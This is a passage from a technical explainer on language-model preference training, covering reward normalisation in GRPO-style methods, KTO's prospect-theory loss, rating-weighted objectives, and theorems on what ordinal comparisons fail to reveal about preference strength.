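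Reinforcement learning normally preserves more of a preference's strength. Zhang and colleagues show that a basic policy-gradient update, which makes each sampled response more or less probable in proportion to its reward, breaks down into comparisons between pairs of responses, each weighted by the difference in reward. But developers often rescale the rewards before this update. For later versions of Llama 2, Meta whitened the scores before running proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Whitening shifts and scales the scores so that their mean is zero and their standard deviation is one. If scores from many prompts are whitened together, every reward gap changes by the same factor, so the medical gap remains five times the spelling gap. *Llama 2* justifies whitening as a way to increase stability and properly balance the reward against the penalty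 for moving away from the reference model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, rescales the rewards separately for each prompt. The model writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage, the number that multiplies its update, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes two responses to a medical question, and they receive rewards of 0 and 10. The mean and standard deviation are both 5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. On another prompt, two responses differ only in spelling and receive rewards of 0 and 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are again −1 and +1, and the update signal is the same even though the difference in reward is 100 times smaller.

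Larger groups preserve the relative distances between rewards within a prompt. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so the upper gap is still nine times the lower one. But rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 on another prompt become the same three numbers. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the comparison between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum collect prices to make.

Some variants omit the division. Dr. GRPO, from 2025, only subtracts the group's mean, which gives advantages of ±5 on the medical prompt and ±0.05 on the spelling prompt. It omits the division to avoid giving extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely vary, such as those the model almost always gets right or wrong. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, which gives advantages of ±10 and ±0.1. REBEL uses the raw reward difference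 as its regression target, so it also keeps the ratio of 100 to 1.

Whether dividing a prompt's rewards by their spread does harm depends on where the rewards came from. A reward model trained on binary choices may give widely spread scores on one prompt because people agreed easily on it, and the division keeps that prompt from dominating the update. If the rewards came from prices, the spread measures how much the choice of response matters, and the division removes this information, which the annotators were asked to provide.

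## Objectives that weigh gains and losses differently

The losses in the previous section either take preference strength from annotators or ignore it. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) instead bases magnitude on a theory of how people value gains and losses. Annotators mark single responses as desirable or undesirable, and a curve built into the method determines how strongly each mark affects training.

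### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people's choices between gambles often fail to maximise their expected winnings. In this theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, such as their current wealth. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from the value function that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. With $g$ for the outcome minus the reference point, it is

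$$v(g)=\begin{cases}g^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain}\\ -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss.}\end{cases}$$

Tversky and Kahneman asked people what certain sum they would accept in place of a gamble. The median estimates were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$, though individuals varied.

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each additional dollar matters less (diminishing sensitivity). A gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5, while a gain of \$200 has a value of 105.9, only 1.84 times as much. The factor $\lambda$ produces loss aversion, giving a loss of \$100 a value of −129.5. By this function alone, someone with the median parameters would accept a coin toss that could lose them \$100 only if they could win at least about \$251.

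### From the value function to the KTO loss

KTO applies the same idea to a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The outcome is the log ratio

$$r=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is the implicit reward with its constant set to 1. It is positive when training has made the response more probable.

The reference point $z_0$ is the average log ratio over responses the current model would produce, which equals the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Sampling those responses would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ from the training batch. They pair each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the matching responses because these have unusually large log ratios, since people often picked them as especially good or bad. All examples in the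 batch share the estimate, and training treats it as a constant.

The exponent in the original value function makes training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function, which also flattens for large gains and large losses:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

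The loss on an example is $\lambda_D-v$ or $\lambda_U-v$, depending on its label, where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are separate weights for the two kinds of example. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner.

Let $u$ be the input to $\sigma$, which measures how far the response lies on the correct side of the reference point. The gradient of KTO's loss with respect to $u$ has magnitude $\lambda\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.25 at $u = 0$, about 0.10 at $u = \pm 2$, and 0.007 at $u = \pm 5$. Examples near the reference point therefore have the most influence on training, and those far from it have almost none, even when the model gets them badly wrong. In DPO, the gradient is largest for the pairs that the model gets most wrong, with a magnitude of 0.99 at a gap of −5.

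When training starts, every log ratio is zero, so every example has the same push if the weights are equal. Training then treats a dangerous medical answer and a misspelt sentence the same if both are labelled "undesirable". However, users who rate single responses might approve of the misspelt sentence and reject only the dangerous answer. Their labels would then distinguish a prompt with one bad response from a prompt with two good ones, which a comparison cannot do.

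Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly gave up this advantage in their experiments. Their datasets consisted of pairs, so they labelled every preferred response desirable and every rejected one undesirable, an assumption they call naive. For datasets with ratings, they suggest setting a threshold between desirable and undesirable and giving extreme scores more weight, but they left the design of losses for scores to later work.

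### A cardinal curve with a binary label

KTO's utility function is cardinal because training adds up its values, so the sizes of the differences between them affect the result. Its labels mark each response only as desirable or undesirable, and the number that enters the function is a change in the model's own probabilities, not an annotator's rating of how good or bad the response was. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that a utility curve for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the way people value text.

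*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives the KTO loss for a two-class classifier and describes it as a variant of logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no label. Logistic regression makes no claim about human utility. KTO adds a reference point, smaller updates from extreme examples and the option of unequal weights.

KTO can express loss aversion through its weights on desirable and undesirable examples, but both equal 1 by default. The logistic curve is symmetric, so by default KTO treats a gain and a loss of the same size alike. Descriptions of the method often miss this. *AAPA* (2025) describes the term for undesirable examples as more heavily weighted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but lists both default weights as 1.0. *Aligning Cultural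 Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) uses these defaults.

In practice the weights mainly correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32,$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. After this correction, good examples count as much as bad ones or somewhat more, which is the reverse of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, attributes the weights to loss aversion in one passage and to class imbalance in another, and advises a ratio between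 1:1 and 4:3.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied $\lambda_D$ with $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1, training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. They tested it on maths problems (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and programming (HumanEval).

| Weight on desirable examples | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
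| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The first row weights undesirable examples twice as heavily as desirable ones, close to the estimate of 2.25 for human loss aversion, and it has by far the lowest score on BIG-Bench Hard. These benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so the result doesn't show that loss aversion would be harmful where the main aim is to avoid dangerous answers.

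KTO's unequal weights also differ from Tversky and Kahneman's $\lambda$ because they depend on a response's label, whereas $\lambda$ depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. A desirable response that has become less probable than the reference point implies counts as a loss but keeps the weight $\lambda_D$. The two schemes match only once training has moved every desirable response above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

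The effect of unequal weights is clearest when people disagree about a response. If a share $p$ of them approve, the upward push on its probability is proportional to $p\lambda_D$ and the downward push to $(1-p)\lambda_U$. Training raises the probability only if $p$ exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. This threshold is 50% with equal weights and 69% if undesirable labels count 2.25 times as much as desirable ones. A loss-averse KTO would therefore avoid contested responses, but it would apply the same threshold to medical advice as to spelling.

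DPO has more built-in loss aversion than default KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of "human-aware losses", which apply a non-decreasing value function to the implicit reward minus a reference point, and prove that DPO belongs to it. In DPO, the reference point is the rejected response's reward and the value function is $\log\sigma$. Starting from equal rewards, a gain of 1 raises the function's value by 0.38, while a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.62. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used $\log\sigma$ as KTO's value function, KTO's score fell from 53.5 to 42.5 on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 43.2 on BIG-Bench Hard.

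### Equal preferences, different utilities

A theorem in *KTO* shows that comparisons between responses don't determine how much people value them. Suppose that two responses to a prompt have rewards of 1 and 0 under one reward function and 4 and 3 under another. The functions differ only by a constant, so they predict the same choices and lead to the same best model. But with a reference point of 0 and $\beta=1$, the logistic values are 0.73 and 0.50 under the first function and 0.98 and 0.95 under the second. The improvement is worth about eight times as much under the first function, where the worse response is at the reference point, as under the second, where both responses are well above it.

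More generally, the theorem shows that adding such a constant changes the distribution of values, provided that the reference point stays fixed. If the reference point were the average reward of the responses to that prompt, it would rise by the same constant and the values would not change. The theorem doesn't show that KTO recovers the missing information, which labels made from comparisons do not contain.

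A second theorem deals with contradictory labels. Suppose that a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefer response A to response B, and that the rest prefer B. DPO's best solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $p=0.55$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model was 20 times as likely to produce B as A, the trained model would still be 2.7 times as likely to produce B, although most people prefer A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update with equal weights always makes A more probable relative to B, and conclude that KTO has the better worst case.

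This comparison is between DPO's final solution and the direction of a KTO update. DPO also moves towards A in the example, but it stops before A overtakes B because the objective penalises distance from the reference model. With a 75% majority, the factor would be 59,049. KTO has no finite stopping point here. With a fixed reference point, its loss keeps falling as A becomes more probable, whether the majority is 55% or 95%, and the size of the majority affects only the speed. KTO therefore discards the choice frequencies from which Bradley–Terry infers reward gaps. It also does not protect a minority with intense preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

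Their other argument about noise is that KTO's updates shrink far from the reference point. If a good response is mislabelled "undesirable", training on similar examples may raise its probability far above the reference point, where the wrong label has almost no effect. The same mechanism can keep KTO from fitting correct labels that are hard to learn. They therefore expect DPO to work better on consistent preference data and KTO on noisy or contradictory data, and they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data if KTO underfits.

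### Comparisons with DPO

The 2024 experiments began with a baseline that had almost no information about magnitude. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on these fixed responses with a version of PPO. They used Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the example answers from supervised fine-tuning. The baseline matched DPO on every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings. This result is less impressive because none of the methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

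KTO matched DPO across these sizes when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. On UltraFeedback, replacing DPO with KTO raised the GSM8K score from 40.0 to 53.5 but lowered the score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 36.5 to 31.2.

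Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two further tests of whether KTO depended on its training examples having come from preference pairs. In the first, they kept only one response from each UltraFeedback pair, and KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K. In the second, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO.

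In a human evaluation with 214 comparisons per method, people preferred KTO's output to the example answer 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% for KTO and 60.0% for DPO, and the difference was not significant. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that their theorem about utilities may help explain KTO's advantage. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, since KTO also differs from DPO in its curve and its reference point.

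Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) applied KTO to images in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*. They found that a logistic utility curve performed better than one that was concave everywhere or one that was convex everywhere. They labelled an image desirable if anyone had ever preferred it, and the resulting model beat a version trained with DPO in 61.8% of comparisons on one automatic preference score and 51.6% on another.

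Later work on language models gives less support for the reference point. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, found unstable rewards and gradients during KTO training. It suggests that the reference point, $z_0$, may make the loss flatten at the wrong moment, and proposes a modified version of KTO.

### Perceived probabilities

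KTO omits a second component of prospect theory, a weighting function that replaces the real probability of each outcome with a perceived one. The function is needed because people tend to overweight extreme outcomes and underweight ordinary ones. *HUMANLINE* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble that pays \$50 with a probability of 60% and \$100 with a probability of 20%. A person might act as if these probabilities were 50% and 30%.

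They use this idea to explain why online training, on the model's own fresh responses, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset. Fresh responses better match people's perception of what the model can produce. They also prove that clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that removes the benefit of moving a token's probability too far from its previous value, is a special case of a sampling procedure that mimics distorted perception. This procedure ignores a token when the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, or the inverse of that ratio, falls below a random threshold.

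The resulting recipe modifies DPO, KTO or GRPO by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one, and by clipping each token's log ratio before computing the loss, with different upper and lower limits. On instruction-following, online training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, and offline training with the modified losses closed this gap. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh limit the claim to data to which the starting model already assigns fairly high probability. They also assume that people distort probabilities of text as they distort probabilities of monetary outcomes. Their method changes how much each token contributes to training, but it adds no information about how much a person preferred one response to another.

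### Adding ratings to desirability

Diverse Preference Learning (DPL) does add such information. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, object that KTO reduces detailed ratings to binary labels. Their objective adds up three terms for each pair and maximises

$$a\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+c\log\sigma(d)+e\log\big(1-\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, the second widens the reward gap $d$ as in a Bradley–Terry loss, and the third lowers the probability of the rejected response. DPL therefore combines objectives for single responses with a comparison, and it uses no reference model. The DPL-O version calculates rewards from the log odds of a response, and the DPL-N version uses the average log-probability per token.

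The ratings determine the weights $a$, $c$ and $e$. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10, a score of at least 7 counts as accepted, a score of at least 4 but below 7 as partially accepted, and anything lower as rejected. If the medical answers score 9 and 2, all three weights are 1. If the spelling pair scores 9 and 8, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, so the model learns only to imitate the better response. If both responses score below 4, only the third term remains.

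These categories are a crude measure of preference strength. Scores of 10 and 7 fall in the same category, so the comparison term has no weight, while scores of 7 and 6 fall in different categories and give it a weight of 0.75. Nath and colleagues chose the weights through a limited search guided by intuition.

In the DPL experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, was trained with six methods, and GPT-4o picked the best output. On UltraFeedback, DPL-O won 21.3% of the time, KTO 17.1% and SimPO 13.2%. On news summaries, DPL-O won 22.9%, KTO 15.2% and DPL-N 13.7%. KTO was slightly ahead of both versions of DPL on safety in the UltraFeedback test. DPL changes the loss as well as the weights, so DPL-O's lead over KTO can't be attributed to preference strength alone. DPL-O and DPL-N use the same ratings and weights, so the difference between them shows how much the choice of reward formula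 matters.

### Bending the reward itself

A developer can also apply a loss-averse curve to a reward model's scores before reinforcement learning. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, do this for systems that add a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score. Their concern is that a very helpful response can earn a high total despite being dangerous. They borrow from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions in economics under which a good is extremely valuable when scarce and each further unit adds less. In the version they selected, a score $r$ with an acceptable threshold $\tau$ becomes

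$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau\\ 2\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

They set $\tau=0$ and transformed only the harmlessness score. Before the transformation, a response with a helpfulness of 4 and a harmlessness of −3 has the same total, 1, as a response with scores of 1 and 0. Afterward, the totals are −2 and 1, so the safer response wins. At the threshold, the curve is twice as steep below as above, which is close to the human estimate of 2.25. Unlike KTO's default weights, this is loss aversion in Kahneman and Tversky's sense, because the slope depends on the side of the reference point.

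Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and used a larger Gemma model as the judge. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons with the untransformed baseline were ties, and the new model won 75% of the rest, or about 34 wins and 11 losses per 100 comparisons. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Removing the steeper penalty below the threshold but keeping the logarithm lowered the win rate on helpfulness to 7%, because the model often evaded the question. With the penalty but no logarithm, the model won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, so most of the benefit came from the penalty.

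Using a curve this way requires more of the reward model than ordinary RLHF does. Suppose two responses to one prompt have harmlessness scores of 1 and −1, and two responses to another have scores of 4 and 2. Bradley–Terry treats the pairs identically, since both gaps are 2. After the transformation, the first gap is 2.7 and the second is 0.5. The difference is useful if zero marks the same level of harm on every prompt, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure this.

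## Proofs about what orderings alone cannot reveal

A loss function can use preference strength only if annotators reported it or the developer assumes some way to infer it. Several theorems describe what a developer loses by training on orderings alone. Some concern one person weighing many prompts against each other, and others concern many people disagreeing about one prompt.

### Two models and two prompts

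Whitfill and Slocum start from one developer's preferences over whole models, so their argument does not depend on disagreement between people. The developer compares models by all their answers together, and a preference on a single prompt is a preference between two models that differ only in their answer to that prompt.

They prove that no algorithm trained only on ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred of the models available to it. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 gives the better-spelled answer to a history question, and the models are otherwise identical. Anna and Ben agree about which answer is better on each prompt. Anna cares more about the medical question, so she prefers Model 1 overall, while Ben cares more about the history question and prefers Model 2. Since they would label every pair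 the same way, their datasets are identical. An algorithm given the same data and models must select the same model for both of them, which is wrong for either Anna or Ben.

More labels don't help, because the proof works for a dataset of any size. Longer rankings don't help either. Even choices between gambles, such as a sure answer against an even chance of a better or a worse one, would not separate Anna from Ben if each gamble concerned a single prompt, because the dataset would still not show how much weight one prompt has relative to another.

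In Whitfill and Slocum's example, Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and Model B improves two other answers by 0.2 each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but Model A is better by 99.6 in total. If the medical correction were worth only 0.3, annotators would give the same three labels, but Model B would be better by 0.1.

A related theorem specifies how much a developer needs to know. Whitfill and Slocum assume that preferences over models are complete, transitive and continuous, and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which is preferred. A developer with such preferences ranks models by

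$$\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

which adds up the expected reward on every prompt. Two reward functions produce the same ranking of models exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

The multiplier $a$ is the same for all prompts, while the constant $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the two medical answers have rewards of 0 and 100. Adding 50 to both doesn't change which model is better, because every model must give some medical answer and so gains the same 50. Multiplying the rewards on all three prompts by 10 doesn't change it either. But multiplying only the medical rewards by 0.001 shrinks the gap between the two answers from 100 to 0.1 and makes Model B the better model. Ordinal labels can't rule out this last change, because the better medical answer still has the higher reward, so in effect they leave a separate unknown multiplier on every prompt.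 Prices remove these separate multipliers by measuring all the gaps in one unit, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that accurate prices for every pair are enough to find the best model.

### When orderings are enough

The theorem does not apply if one of the available models gives the best response to every prompt. That model has the highest reward in every term of the sum, so Anna and Ben would both choose it, and a developer could identify it from rankings alone. Magnitude matters when improving the response to one prompt makes the response to another worse.

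The penalty for moving away from the reference model can create such a trade-off even in a network with unlimited capacity. Suppose the reference model gives the better response half the time on both a medical prompt and a spelling prompt. Making the better response certain on one prompt requires a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With a total allowance of 1.39, the model can become certain on both, so the labels are sufficient. With an allowance of 0.69, it can become certain on one prompt and stay at 50% on the other, or reach 89% on both. If the better response is worth 100 on the medical prompt and 0.2 on the spelling prompt, using the whole allowance on the medical prompt gives an expected value of 100.1, compared with 89.2 for an even split and 50.2 for using it all on the spelling prompt. The labels record one win per prompt in every case, so they provide no basis for choosing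 among these plans.

Limited capacity has a similar effect, because updates for one prompt change weights that the network also uses for others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs was higher at the end than at the start. They interpret this as evidence of trade-offs between prompts. Mistaken labels or poor generalisation could also raise the loss on some pairs, so the result doesn't show how many of these increases a larger model would have avoided.

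### Whether choice frequencies measure importance

Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that a person always gives the same label to the same pair. The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that people choose inconsistently, and more so when the reward gap is small. If this is right, the proof does not hold. Suppose Anna's reward gap is 3 on the medical pair and 1 on the spelling pair, and Ben's gaps are the reverse. Anna would choose the better medical answer 95% of the time and the better spelling 73% of the time, and Ben's percentages would be swapped. With enough repeated choices, their datasets would differ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that repeated choices by one person who follows this model would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant.

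Whitfill and Slocum reply that an obvious spelling correction and a correction to dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every time, so a Bradley–Terry model would assign both about the same gap. How often a response wins depends on how easily people can tell it is better, as well as on how much the difference matters. Conversely, if annotators can't tell which of two drug doses is correct, they will split about evenly even though the difference could be fatal.

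Large gaps would be hard to measure even if the Bradley–Terry formula were correct. A gap of 10 means people choose the worse response about once in 22,000 judgements, and a gap of 100 means they practically never do. Distinguishing the two would take tens of thousands of judgements of one pair. A gap of 0.2 means people choose the worse response 45% of the time. Gains of 100 and 0.2 could therefore both fit the formula only if annotators barely noticed the smaller gain.

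Whitfill and Slocum also offer two pieces of empirical evidence. On held-out pairs, the implicit reward gaps from Cardinal DPO, which trains on prices, matched the annotators' prices with a mean squared error 56% lower than those from DPO. This suggests that DPO doesn't recover stated prices from choices, although a method trained to predict prices should have an advantage on this test. The second piece of evidence is weaker. They argue that Bradley–Terry requires prices to follow a logistic distribution, and the prices they collected were more concentrated. But the model's logistic assumption applies to noise in repeated choices about one pair, not to how gaps vary across pairs.

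Their remaining objection is that most pairs have only one label. Reward models partly overcome this by pooling similar pairs. Suppose 100 prompts each have one pair in which the better response corrects a dosage. Each pair is labelled once, and annotators choose the correction in 95 of them. A network that represents these pairs alike will fit a reward gap of about 2.9 to all of them. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives conditions under which this works when utility is a linear function of known features. Classical ranking models need a chain of comparisons that connects all the alternatives, but with shared parameters, the choice probabilities can determine the utilities even when some groups of alternatives are never compared with each other.

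Pooling estimates gaps accurately only when the pairs grouped together have similar gaps. If half the pairs that a network treats as alike have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 6, annotators will choose the better response about 75% of the time. The network will then infer a gap of 1.1 for all of them, although the average gap is 3.

Shared parameters can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward model can use only the length of a response, so the reward is a constant times the length. Everyone ranks a response of 12 sentences first, one of 2 sentences second and one of 3 sentences third. The loss is lowest when the constant is positive, because the longest response beats the other two and is much longer than both. The model therefore scores the 3-sentence response above the 2-sentence one, contrary to everyone's ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey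 by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues which shows that such reversals can occur for a broad class of losses when the reward is linear in fixed features. Later work extended the theorem to richer reward models. A large network has many more features than this example, but the theorem means that pooling does not, in general, guarantee that the model will preserve a unanimous preference.

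So single labels are a less serious obstacle than Whitfill and Slocum suggest, but pooling does nothing about near-unanimous choices.

### Prompts as voters

Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm must sometimes select the wrong model, but not how much worse that model can be. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) calculate this loss by treating training as an election. They assume that pretraining gives a model a fixed set of capabilities, and that later training only changes which capability the model uses for which prompt. Each prompt is a voter and each capability is a candidate. A prompt's ballot ranks the capabilities by the quality of the responses they produce.

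The model can't treat every prompt separately, so it sorts prompts into groups and uses one capability, or one random mixture of capabilities, for each group. Zhao and colleagues compare these groups to electoral districts. They also assume the developer has unlimited, perfectly accurate comparisons, so neither annotator error nor a lack of data can explain a bad result.

In their simplest example, the model can't distinguish three prompts and must use the same capability for all of them. These values fit the example:

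| Capability | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Capability C has the highest total, although it never ranks first, but RLHF would choose A. When a reward model can give every response its own score, fitting Bradley–Terry ranks the responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, so A receives 4 Borda points, C 3 and B 2.

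Another voting rule would not solve the problem. If C's utilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the ranking of the capabilities on every prompt would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.9 and A would be the best choice. Because the rankings are the same, a rule that selects C in the first case also selects it in the second.

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the method achieves a fifth of what was possible. They prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm trained on comparisons alone, some set of utilities produces a distortion of at least a constant times $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of capabilities.

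A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. There are 100 capabilities, and the model can't distinguish between prompts. The prompts are split into 10 equal groups, each of which ranks a different capability first and the others in a fixed order. From these rankings, the algorithm sets how often to use each capability. It must use at least one of the 10 top-ranked capabilities no more than 10% of the time.

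The rankings are compatible with utilities that make this neglected favourite very valuable. Suppose it is worth 1 to the group that ranks it first, and every other capability is worth almost nothing to them. For all other groups, suppose every capability is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. Always using the neglected capability would give an average utility of $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$. The algorithm achieves at most $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.019$, so its distortion is at least 5.7. With $m$ capabilities and $\sqrt m$ groups, the same calculation gives a distortion of about $\sqrt m/2$.

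Zhao and colleagues extend this to models that can distinguish some prompts. They show that the groups can be arranged so that, however the model learns to sort prompts, it still mixes the groups almost evenly. This requires many more prompts than the model has internal categories. The bound becomes trivial if the model can handle each prompt separately, which agrees with the exception to Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. The bound also describes the worst case, where utilities are chosen to defeat the algorithm, so it doesn't predict how much an ordinary training run will lose.

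Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning is a realistic case. Some models backtrack, returning to earlier steps to check them, which makes answers longer but can catch mistakes. Suppose backtracking makes the answer worse by 0.05 on each of 80 prompts, and improves it by 1 on each of the other 20 by rescuing a wrong answer. The gains total 20 and the losses total 4, but the backtracking answer loses the comparison on 80 of the 100 prompts. On 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, Zhao and colleagues paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not, and a language model annotator preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. This supports only half of the argument, because they excluded the prompts on which backtracking would correct a wrong answer.

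### Noise and a few cardinal answers

The three-prompt example and the square-root bound assume noiseless labels, so a defender of Bradley–Terry could again object that inconsistent choices would reveal the missing magnitudes. Zhao and colleagues respond that the developer would have to know in advance how noise relates to preference strength, and that comparisons can't verify this relationship. They illustrate it with what they call linear scores. Under this version of Bradley–Terry, the probability of choosing the first of two responses with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ is

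$$\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}.$$

Under linear scores, utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a 90% probability of choosing the better response, and so do utilities of 0.09 and 0.01, despite a gap ten times smaller. With the exponential scores used in RLHF, the probabilities would be 69% and 52%. Choices under linear scores therefore reveal the ratio of two utilities on one prompt but not how much that prompt matters compared with others. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow in proportion to $m$. This is worse than the noiseless bound of $\sqrt m$, which holds even when the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, because here some prompts can matter far more than others.

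If rewards $r$ fit a set of choices under exponential scores, then utilities $u=e^r$ fit them exactly as well under linear scores, so choice data can't show which version is right. But the developer's decision can depend on the version. A model with rewards of 3 and 0 on two prompts averages 1.5, which is lower than the average of 2 for a model with rewards of 2 and 2. After conversion to $e^r$, the first model has the higher average, 10.5 compared with 7.4.

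A small amount of cardinal data removes most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule by Amanatidis and colleagues that combines rankings with a number of cardinal questions proportional to $(\log m)^2$ and keeps the distortion below a constant, however large the number of candidates $m$ is. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt m$ by 10 but $(\log m)^2$ by only 4. In preference training, these questions might ask annotators to flag especially poor responses or to say how strong some preferences are. The rule comes from elections without districts, and it needs answers that reflect true utility. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to get such answers from annotators.

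They also suggest telling annotators to mark a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the backtracking example, this would turn the 80 small losses into ties and leave the 20 large gains. This approach works only when it is enough to separate important differences from unimportant ones.

### When people disagree

Gölz and colleagues return to elections in which the voters are people. They accept Bradley–Terry for each individual and ask what a developer can learn when individuals have different utilities. Each user values each response between 0 and 1, and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

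$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. At $\kappa=4.6$, a user would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time.

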